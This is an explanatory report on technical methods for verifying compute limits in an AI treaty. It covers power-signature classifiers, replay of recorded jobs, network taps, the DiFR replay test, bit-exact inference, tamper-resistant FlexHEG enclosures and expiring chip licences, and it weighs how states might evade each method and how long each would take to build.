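A classifier trained on one country's computers may perform badly on another's, because the chips, software and models can all differ. The state under inspection can also exploit the verifier's uncertainty about what normal work should look like there. Scher and Thiergart suggest solving both problems by letting inspectors read the code briefly.

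The operator would first run its most common permitted jobs, such as answering questions with a particular model on 128 H100s. Inspectors would read the code to confirm what was running, and record the chips' power draw and network traffic during each job. They would use these recordings to train a classifier for that data centre, then give up their access to the code.

From then on, the inspectors would check only whether the measurements stayed close to an approved baseline. If the measurements moved too far from it, the inspectors could ask to see the code again. Disguised training would have to match the power and traffic patterns of a specific permitted job on the same chips, which is much harder than looking roughly like inference.

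This would reveal less than permanent access. A model answering questions about sport probably produces much the same readings as one answering questions about cybersecurity, so inspectors could record the baseline with harmless questions and never see the secret ones. They would still learn how the code worked, so they would need the same limits on contact with home as resident inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart grade the method "high" and estimate that it would take under two years to build. They are optimistic partly because earlier researchers recognised jobs on large computers from their power use, though those researchers did not face operators trying to deceive them. The estimate also depends on how much the readings for one job vary from day to day. If they vary widely, inspectors must either investigate many false alarms or accept a range wide enough to hide some training.

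Frequent software changes would cause a similar problem, because each major change could alter the readings and require a new baseline. An operator that updated its models every few weeks would repeatedly have to let inspectors see its code. The method suits data centres that run a few popular models in large volumes better than research centres that constantly try new ones.

Verifiers would also need sensors that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these would take one to three years, and add that making enough for millions of chips could take many months or a couple of years. Baker and colleagues list how to design suitable sensors as an open problem, though existing devices might be good enough. They also want better ways to predict how much power a given job will use on a given set of chips, which would let verifiers check a baseline against an independent calculation.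 Without that check, an operator could run its code inefficiently while inspectors recorded the baseline, then run it efficiently later and use the spare capacity for something else.

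## Recording and re-running declared work

If the operator of a data centre keeps a full record of what its chips do, verifiers can re-run a random sample of the recorded work and check that it gives the declared results, rather than infer what the chips did from power and traffic. If the results match and the record accounts for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, too few hours remain for a large forbidden training run. The method covers every check that Baker and colleagues list except the search for hidden data centres.

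### From records to chip-hours

The operator first records each job's code, model weights, input and output, along with which chips ran it and when. The operator keeps this record and sends the verifier only a hash of each entry, which is a short string of characters computed from the entry's data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find other data that produces the same hash. Sending the hash therefore commits the operator to one version of the record without revealing its contents.

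An operator could leave a forbidden job out of the record, so the verifier also needs evidence from a source other than the operator. One source is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. A tap on the only cable into a group of chips captures every prompt that goes in and every reply that comes out, and the operator has to explain all of it. The chips' built-in software can also provide evidence by periodically logging a hash of the weights in memory.

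The verifier then chooses entries at random, and the operator loads the data behind them into a secured computer. This computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and compares the results. To check a chatbot's reply, it runs the same model on the same prompt. To check training, it needs copies of the weights that the operator saved at intervals. It loads one copy, repeats the training that followed, and compares the result with the next copy.

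Checking replies takes much less computation than checking training. Repeating one hour of training on 10,000 chips would take a 100-chip replay computer about four days. Saving the weights more often would shorten each piece of training to be repeated, but would take much more storage.

By the same arithmetic as for chip counts, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false entry if 0.1% of the entries in a record are false, however long the record is. The verifier should make each entry's chance of being checked proportional to the chip-hours it lists. Otherwise, a state could hide a forbidden run in a few very large entries that the sample would probably miss.

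The last step is to add up the verified chip-hours. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 of these chips, or 6.9 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to account for about 97% of the site's chip-hours. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure is 99.7%. A state could spread the run over a year and use a quarter as many chips, which raises the figures to 99.2% and 99.9%.

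The total is only as accurate as the estimate of how long each job should have taken. An operator could declare 100 chip-hours for a job that took 95 and use the other five for something else. Across this site, that would free 5,000 chips, more than the 10^25 run needs. Re-running a job gives the verifier an independent measure of how many chip-hours it takes, but only if the replay uses software as efficient as the operator's. For strict limits, this timing error may matter more than the sampling error.

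### Why the 2024 estimates were long

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of the method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the chips' owner would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights were produced. Inspectors would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The proposal relied on the chips' built-in software keeping accurate logs, which inspectors would need to retrieve.

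Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that re-running would take one to five years to develop, and that a data centre trusted by both sides would take one to six. The need for a trusted data centre largely explains how long re-running would take, because someone has to own the computer that repeats the work. A computer owned by the prover might report a match regardless of the data, and one owned by the verifier might send the prover's weights to the verifier. A computer that both sides trust would solve this, but it would need chips that both sides trust.

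Nobody knows how to establish such trust in a complex chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would have struggled to reveal the sabotage. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

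### Re-running on chips that each side trusts

Cankaya, of MIRI, recommends abandoning the shared chip. An earlier version of the design, which Cankaya reviews in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, still needed network taps that both sides trusted. In the 2026 version, each side relies only on its own electronics and monitors what the other side's electronics send out.

The taps belong to the verifier but sit in the prover's data centre. They hash the traffic and send the hashes out through an optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre gives the prover an identical copy of the signal. The prover already has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the taps are sending nothing else. To remove any message hidden in the signal's timing or colour, the prover also passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to electricity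 and back. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the prover's equipment has not changed the hashes.

Re-running takes place in a sealed room in the same building, on at least three separate computers. One belongs to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Every computer receives the same data, repeats the same work and produces the same kind of short answer, such as a list of the hashes it checked. The answer leaves the room only if it is the same on every computer.

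If the prover's computer falsely reported a match, the verifier's computer would give a different answer. If the verifier's computer hid a secret in its answer, that answer would differ from the others and stay in the room. A deliberately different answer could still leak one bit of information, because the verifier would notice that no answer had arrived. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

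The verifier's computer also needs a powerful AI chip to repeat the work quickly, and the verifier may not fully trust that chip either. Cankaya suggests using a very simple processor to control it. The simple processor gives the AI chip the input but withholds the result that the prover declared, then compares the chip's result with the declared one. A sabotaged chip therefore can't copy the declared result and has to do the calculation to produce a match.

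Both sides still have to trust the splitters, one-way optical links, walls and seals they share, but these are far simpler than a processor. A common type of splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which each side can examine under a microscope.

The design has two weaknesses that better electronics would not remove. Three computers protect each other only if they don't share a flaw, and most advanced AI chips come from the same factories. Using ordinary processors for some of the replay would help, but it would be slower. The design also relies heavily on guards, because anyone who could enter the room unobserved could copy the prover's secrets or replace a computer. Cankaya thinks the room might need only about three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

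Faulty software or a stray cosmic ray can also change a result, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but does not specify the procedure. Without an agreed procedure, a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction, and a software bug could get an honest state accused of cheating.

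### Why the same work can give different numbers

Re-running is complicated because repeating a calculation on AI chips often doesn't give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

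An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing together (the batch size). A different order can change the result slightly. This sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely words a model produces, and the rest of the reply then develops differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different replies.

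A verifier who insisted on an exact match would therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting any plausible reply would give dishonest operators room to cheat. DiFR is a statistical test designed to leave very little room for cheating. It relies on how language models generate text. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can regenerate them.

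The verifier feeds the prompt and the declared reply through its own copy of the model, adds the same random numbers and notes which token it would have picked at each position. If this differs from the declared token, the test measures how far apart the two totals are:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_d + T × g_d)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness to add. The verifier's token is v and the declared token is d. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If rounding has changed the outcome of a close choice, δ is small. A different model or setting tends to make δ larger and more often nonzero. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

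The verifier already has the whole reply, so it can process all positions at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the text. A mismatch at one position does not affect the next, because the verifier always continues from the declared text.

In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They also tested whether DiFR could detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered output, DiFR scored above 0.999 with 300 tokens. A variant that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed two tokens, but the operator has to send the fingerprints with each reply. This variant shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

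DiFR was less sensitive when the honest runs came from different types of chip. With a 30-billion-weight model on a mixture of A100s and H200s, it could not reliably detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. It performed well when the prover and verifier both used H200s. Replay under a treaty would therefore work better on hardware that matches the prover's, which is easier to arrange in a room inside the prover's own data centre.

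An operator could still hide a message in the remaining tolerance by choosing between almost equally likely tokens to encode data, then blaming the choices on rounding. In related work by some of the same researchers, a replay test with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 limited this channel to less than 0.5% of what a token could carry, or about 0.1 bits. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that even with so small a leak per token, 200,000 chips at full output could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

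That is a serious risk if a state has secretly trained a model on monitored chips and wants to move it off them. The leak would be much less useful for training across small groups of chips, because a pod of 128 chips would leak only about 3 KB per second, about a fortieth of the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for the links between pods.

### Reproducing results exactly

The operator can close most of this channel by recording what determined the rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several model families on two widely used, unmodified inference programs. The results were identical to the last bit, even across different chips of the same type, whenever the chip type, software, weight format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same.

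The one exception involved some programs for unpacking compressed weights, in which the chip adds partial results in whatever order they finish. Switching to another program solved the problem. Of the conditions that matter, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one number per pass through the model. The text of the other requests in the batch had no effect.

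Cankaya also wrote software for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's A100, H100, L40 and L40S chips. It predicted every bit of the intermediate results of a small model, Qwen 3 4B. Most tests covered single blocks of the model, but one covered a complete pass. In principle, a verifier could use such software to check work without owning or trusting the same chips. The software is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed.

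These findings are compatible with Karvonen and colleagues' view that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice. Karvonen and colleagues had in mind customers who don't know exactly how a provider runs its model, while Cankaya assumes a treaty would require the operator to record those details. Both studies used publicly available models and programs, so it is harder to judge from them whether exact reproduction would work with the leading companies' own software. Exact replay would also require the operator to bring its custom software into the sealed room, which would make the room a more valuable target for spies.

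An operator can instead use software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published a version in 2025 that cut its chips' output by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported a version with minimal loss of speed for its V4 model. If DeepSeek's result holds elsewhere, making work reproducible is unlikely to slow chips enough to prevent an agreement.

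### Tapping the cables

Stock exchanges already use network taps to keep complete, precisely timed records of trades. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens. An AI data centre has far more internal traffic than an exchange, but its traffic with the outside world is mostly text and surprisingly light.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a unit of 256 H100s or similar chips sends out about 385,000 tokens a second. With 250 bytes of packaging around each token, this comes to less than one gigabit per second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. A site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic as a precaution and estimates that the main components would cost $885,000. This is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a large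 xAI data centre.

The estimate covers parts but not guards, replay computers or storage. Storage would probably cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that keeping a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips could take about 1,260 petabytes of disks, costing roughly €22.5 million. Even with their deliberately wasteful assumptions, this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tapping outside connections.

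Internal traffic is much harder to tap. The chips exchange so much data that a verifier could probably record only random samples of it. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the price of the data centre, and tapping the links to storage 0.3% to 0.5%. Engineers still have to find out whether a splitter would leave enough light for the fastest links to work.

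Many of the shortest links use copper, which a splitter cannot tap. To copy this traffic, network equipment makers would have to change their products, and they would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Copper is also spreading as companies pack more chips into each connected group. Some of Google's systems connect more than 9,000 chips in one group, and Cankaya notes that a whole training run for a leading model could finish inside such a group without its traffic crossing a tap placed between groups.

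If the chips are only supposed to run finished models, inspectors can divide them into groups of a few hundred and tap each group's outside connections. If large-scale training is permitted, inspectors need a much bigger enclosure or taps on the internal links. An agreement that confined training to a few sites would be easier to verify, because most of the world's chips would need only the cheaper taps on outside connections.

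### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

A tap on the outside connection has to do more than copy traffic, because a dishonest operator could hide messages in details that the record does not include. The sender can freely fill in some fields in each packet's header, and the exact time a packet leaves can also carry information. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed removes these details before the traffic leaves the building.

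The gateway overwrites the packets' free fields with random numbers. If one side alone chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages, so both sides contribute. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, hashes their contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

A hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and use them to look up each token in the reply. Hashing at least ten tokens together makes this impractical.

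Some gaps remain after these steps. For example, an operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through a reply and use the length of the broken reply as a signal. At normal failure rates, 200,000 chips could send only about a kilobit a day this way, which is too little to send a model but enough for a short answer to an important question. Re-running a model also does not reproduce ordinary maintenance traffic, such as a temperature reading or a technician's commands, so the parties would have to set rules to limit such traffic.

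Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. The demonstration might use a single server, and the estimate does not include hardening the device against attack by a state. The researchers have so far described the design and simulated part of it in software, and they say it still needs testing on real equipment.

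### Pilots and test sites

Two small companies are turning these designs into hardware. After AI company employees called for pacing tools in July 2026, Amodo published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo was still building the pilot and gave no results. It is also working on tap design, power analysis and methods for wiping a chip's memory, which would destroy any unreported data stored there.

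The other company, Lucid Computing, has concentrated on finding out how such systems fail. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to install two servers, with 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the equipment, and the institute's red team plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The attacks include replacing built-in software, faking power readings, sending data by hidden routes and physically tampering with the servers. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

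The first set of equipment checks where the chips are and which model they have loaded, and compares a signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network use. It does not re-run any work, but Lucid plans to build prototypes for that later and let red teams attack those too. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

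Lucid Computing also reports Amodo's grades for progress across the field. The algorithms for re-running had advanced well, but four other areas were "not on track": securing the replay computers, reporting results, proving that taps were correctly installed, and physical security. Adversarial testing of re-running had not started. The companies have an interest in attracting funding for this work, but the grades fit the published evidence, which is mostly about algorithms and designs.

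| Part of the system | Stage in 2026 | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Taps that record traffic | Deployed at stock exchanges | Security against a state |
| Statistical tests of replies | Demonstrated on public models | Tests against determined cheating |
| Exact replay | Demonstrated on public models | Speed, and leading companies' software |
| Gateway on outside connections | Design, with a partial simulation | A working device |
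| Taps and re-running together | Pilot under construction | Results and red teaming |
| Room with three rival computers | Design | Everything after the design |

Commercial demand could speed up the first half of this work. Customers who rent a model want to know that the provider has not swapped it for a cheaper version, and DiFR's code is already public. When the developer of the model Kimi K2 compared outside providers with its own version, some matched it only 61% to 72% of the time on one rough measure. AI companies also want to detect sabotage of their own systems. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the non-profit FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights. Neither group needs a room with three rival computers, so governments would probably have to pay for one.

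Cankaya's design goal is a system that parties could deploy in weeks or months, but Lucid's schedule gives a better idea of the pace. Scher and Thiergart assume that manufacturing and installing other retrofitted devices would take about a year. If the same holds here and adversarial testing takes 18 months, the total is about two and a half years, in the middle of their range for re-running. Removing the need for a shared chip makes the upper end of that range less likely, but the system would still need testing.

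### Inspectors and guarded rooms until then

Operators can start keeping records before the replay system is ready. A program can combine the hashes of a day's jobs into one string of 64 characters, which a resident inspector could copy onto paper. The operator would then have to store the data until the verifier could check it. A state that falsified its records in the first year would risk being caught in the third, when better tools became available. It could then refuse to hand over the data, but the other parties would treat the refusal as a warning.

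Hashes alone would not reveal a job that the operator left out. But inspectors who had counted the chips would know how many chip-hours to expect, so the operator would have to account for the missing hours with invented jobs. Re-running a sample of the recorded jobs would later expose the invented ones.

Inspectors could also supervise some manual re-running. They would pick jobs from the record, and the operator's staff would repeat them in a guarded room on chips that the verifier had bought or chosen at random from the operator's stock. The inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Any chips they brought would stay in the room afterwards, because their memory might contain the prover's secrets.

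This arrangement has a precedent in nuclear inspections. Cankaya describes two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, which measure a warhead's radiation inside a closed device and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes, so its design stays secret. AI models are harder to protect this way because the computer in the room has to be far more complex than these devices.

Manual checks are slow. At 20 jobs a day, a room would need 15 days to check a large enough sample if 1% of entries were false, and 150 days if 0.1% were. The parties could use the slower schedule for routine checks and give priority to very large jobs, which are the most likely to hide a forbidden training run.

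Guards would still be needed after the electronics were installed. A tap is useless if the operator can run a second cable around it, carry a disk out of the building or use a hidden radio. Under Cankaya's design, inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. To protect against spying, the prover might insist on teams of inspectors with diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

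## Secure chips and tamper-resistant enclosures

A data centre would need fewer inspectors if its chips could prove what they had done, even to a government that distrusted their owner. Engineers have proposed two ways to do this. One builds security into the AI chip, using secret keys, secure start-up and confidential computing. The other, the FlexHEG design, leaves the AI chip unchanged and seals it in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that checks its work.

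### Security built into the chip

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. Secure boot lets the chip start only with built-in software that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version with a known flaw.

To learn what a chip is running, a verifier sends it a random number, as in a location check, and the chip returns a signed reply that includes a hash of the program it has loaded. If the hash matches that of an approved program, the verifier knows that a chip with a genuine key loaded that program. Confidential computing combines these reports with encryption and isolation that prevent the machine's owner from accessing the program while it runs.

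*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that use these features to build a signed record of how a model was trained. The record is hard to fake, but the developer could still train a second model with the features switched off, so a verifier would have to account for every chip-hour that the signed records did not cover.

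Early versions of confidential computing for AI chips protected only one chip at a time. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 of them, and single-chip protection was little use for the largest models. In January 2026 Nvidia launched the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, it was the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every connection. By July Nvidia was "ramping into full production". The customers are companies with sensitive or regulated data (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so commercial demand funded this step without any treaty.

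The racks make part of what researchers wrote earlier that year out of date. In April Ansari listed the lack of multi-chip support as the central limitation, and in May *AViD Workshop 2026* described existing versions as generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models. Even with only 80 GB per chip, a rack of 72 chips would hold 5.8 terabytes, enough to run a very large model. Training is harder to cover because a run on 10,000 chips would span about 140 racks, and the traffic between racks would need the same protection.

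Encrypting more connections does not make the chip itself harder to open. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design the H100's confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in similar features of ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that confidential computing that a state could not defeat would take one to four years to develop. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows whether existing chips could reach that standard or whether manufacturers would have to design new ones.

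### A second processor in an enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the added processor the "guarantee processor" and places it between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read and encrypt everything that goes in or out. The chip's memory is inside the enclosure too. The parts have different jobs:

| Part | What it must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
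| Guarantee processor | Check the chip's work against the rules and sign the result | Rival states must both trust it |
| Interlock | Control the path that data takes into and out of the chip | Keeping up with the traffic |
| Enclosure | Detect intrusion | Letting heat out and allowing repairs |
| Disabling mechanism | Break the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules | False alarms |
| Secure clock | Time the work and the expiry of permissions | The owner may try to stop it |
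| Update system | Accept new rules only when enough parties have signed them | Agreeing who the parties are |

The guarantee processor can be much weaker than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it the processing power of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It could then repeat about 0.5% of the chip's calculations, chosen at random, and compare the results.

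*flex HEGs memo* (2024) already included the interlock in its design, and proposed that instructions pass through the added processor before the AI chip could load them. The best place for the interlock depends on how much data it would have to handle there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to 11% of the chip's own, while encrypting its fast links to other chips would take about 3%. They favour replacing the network card, which handles even less data and often already has encryption circuits. Amazon fits its own network cards to Nvidia machines, so a third party could in principle do the same.

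A network card can monitor only the traffic that leaves its group of chips. To monitor activity inside the group, the guarantee processor would also have to read the chips' memory directly, and a skilled operator might be able to fake those readings. The two routes to a secure chip also conflict, because when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked outside devices from reading the memory. Nvidia would probably have to change its software before an added processor could work alongside confidential computing.

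### What the enclosure must survive

Enclosures detect intrusion in several ways. One design has a mesh of fine wires in its walls, and sensors detect changes in the mesh's electrical properties. Another derives the secret key from physical irregularities in the wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. The second design needs no battery, but regenerating the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine it with sensors that respond within milliseconds.

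How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the agreement needs. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past work. But a state that had made a promise about future work could open the enclosure and ignore the promise, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently, for instance by applying a damaging voltage. False alarms would be affordable if they were rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3.5 million at the price Epoch AI estimated for the Chester data centre. An earthquake that set off thousands of enclosures at once would cost far more.

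Cooling makes the box harder to build than older security enclosures. A leading AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry through a wall meant to keep everything out. One solution is to keep a closed loop of liquid inside the box and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Smaller enclosures are less likely to need opening for repairs. If 5% of chips fail each year, an enclosure with one chip has a 5% chance of needing to be opened that year, compared with 34% for one with eight chips and 98% for one with a full rack of 72. Including spare chips would reduce the need for repairs if the remaining chips could keep working without the broken ones.

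Putting chips in smaller enclosures also makes it more expensive to free a given number of them. As worked out for re-running, a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s. If breaking into an enclosure without trace cost a state $100,000, freeing that many chips would cost $320 million if each enclosure held one chip, but only $4.5 million if each held 72. Nobody knows the true cost, and Petrie and Aarne think the price per device is difficult to estimate, though they think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. Large enclosures are quicker to design, however, because they can follow standard server rack dimensions and need less tailoring to each chip.

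### Counting FLOP across many chips

A FlexHEG could enforce a training limit by counting the FLOP that went into a model. Adding up the chips' running totals would count some FLOP twice, because the chips constantly pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If A added B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

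Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate number for each chip whose work could have influenced its data. When an interlock sends data, it attaches the whole list. The receiving interlock adds any new chips and keeps the higher of the two numbers for any chip already on its list. In the example, A's list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

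An operator could still try to reset the count by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as new data. Auditors could inspect incoming data to rule this out, or the interlock could hold unexplained data for a set time. If each run could use up to 10^26 FLOP and each restart meant a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. The wait would also delay honest developers, so inspecting the data might be better for work that depends on recent information.

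The same processor could check other rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a system that runs only approved programs would take two to five years to build. They estimate two to fifteen years for a system that blocks particular operations, such as the backward pass used in training, and give it their lowest grade. Those operations are hard to block because they are mathematically similar to permitted ones and a developer could write them in many ways.

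### Licences that expire

A chip's operating licence can cover a set time or a set amount of computing, after which a regulator has to renew it. The chip does not have to be online, since an official can deliver the licence on a disk. The regulator can make renewal depend on good behaviour, such as whether snapshots of the chip's memory match the declared records.

Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an AI chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance, and notes that it resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already unlocks processor features for paying customers. A more elaborate design by James Petrie would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to disable part of it. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them, but only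 new chips could have them.

The longer a licence lasts, the more a state could do with its chips after deciding to leave the agreement. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 90-day licence would leave time for about 31 consecutive training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. To prevent even one, the licence would have to expire within 69 hours, or within seven hours for a state with a million such chips. Renewals that frequent would need a permanent connection, and Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that carry licences in but let no data out.

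Licences also give whoever issues them the power to switch off a country's computers. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from a set number of parties. This works poorly with only two rivals, because each could shut down the other's chips if both had to sign, and each could license its own if one signature were enough. Adding a third party and requiring two of the three signatures would give neither rival a veto, provided both trusted the third party. Another safeguard is a reduced level of performance that nobody can revoke, but then nobody could fix a security flaw in that fallback mode without the owner's cooperation. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown on political grounds, even if the technology works.

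### Why the estimates differ

Scher and Thiergart give the following estimates:

| Tool | Estimate | Needs new AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences on existing chips | 1–3 years | No, but unlikely to stop a state without cameras |
| Enclosure and processor added to existing machines | 1–3 years | No |
| Confidential computing at the strength needed | 1–4 years | Possibly |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof chips | 1–5 years | In some designs |
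| Full FlexHEG design | 2–5 years | In some designs |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including replacement | Yes |

The shortest estimates are for equipment that engineers could add to machines already in use. A simple version might only check location or record what a chip does. The full FlexHEG would take longer because it also needs an interlock, a way to disable the chip, secure updates and encrypted links between devices. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofit system that checks complicated rules automatically would take two to four years, and only if the parts turn out to fit existing machines easily.

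Published estimates for new chips mostly agree on development time but disagree on how long it would take to replace existing chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers (CNAS, 2024) proposed on-chip controls that governments could update by software, and expected development to take 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. At recent growth rates, new chips could make up more than half of all compute within another year. Adding that year to these development times gives roughly Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years.

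Aarne, Fist and Withers instead added four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne added 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. For a treaty, the longer figures are more realistic unless inspectors can guard or retrofit the old chips.

Petrie and Aarne propose a modest programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with tasks that add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. Designing the guarantee processor accounts for 10 to 40 of these. A team of 30 might finish in two to three years if the tasks could run in parallel, but manufacturing the hardware and adapting it to each company's machines would add to that time.

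### Prototypes, funding and tests

By the end of 2026, the individual components were further along than the complete system. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan offer a starting point for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne mention a working FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but it only observes the chip from outside and does not control it.

Tamper-resistant enclosures have a longer history, but they have protected smaller hardware. In April 2025, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices protect small processors that handle keys, so their rating is encouraging but weak evidence that an enclosure could protect a hot, heavily cabled AI server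 from attack by a state.

Funders have supported early work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study. The AViD workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, and its organisers offered quick research grants. At the workshop, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving advertised an incubator for new organisations, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding money to carry it out. Such support can start projects, but a full FlexHEG programme would need a much larger commitment from a government or a chip maker.

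Independent testing will matter more than further designs. Petrie and Aarne want outside attackers to test the enclosure, the processor and the software that applies the rules. Lucid Computing's European project does some of this testing on a small scale, by letting a red team physically tamper with two servers. A state would have far more time and better laboratories than the red team.

### Testing another state's model in secret

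Confidential computing could let one state test another's model without either giving up its secrets. Suppose state A has a model and state B has a secret test for dangerous knowledge. They first agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and reports a score. A encrypts its weights and B encrypts its test, and they load both onto a secure machine. Each state sends the machine a decryption key only after the machine attests that it is running the agreed program. The machine wipes its memory after reporting the score.

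A score between 0 and 1,000 itself reveals about 10 bits of information, so 100 tests could reveal about 1,000 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the information in a model's weights, but B could design the questions to learn something specific about how A built the model. The two states would therefore have to limit the number of tests and the precision of each score.

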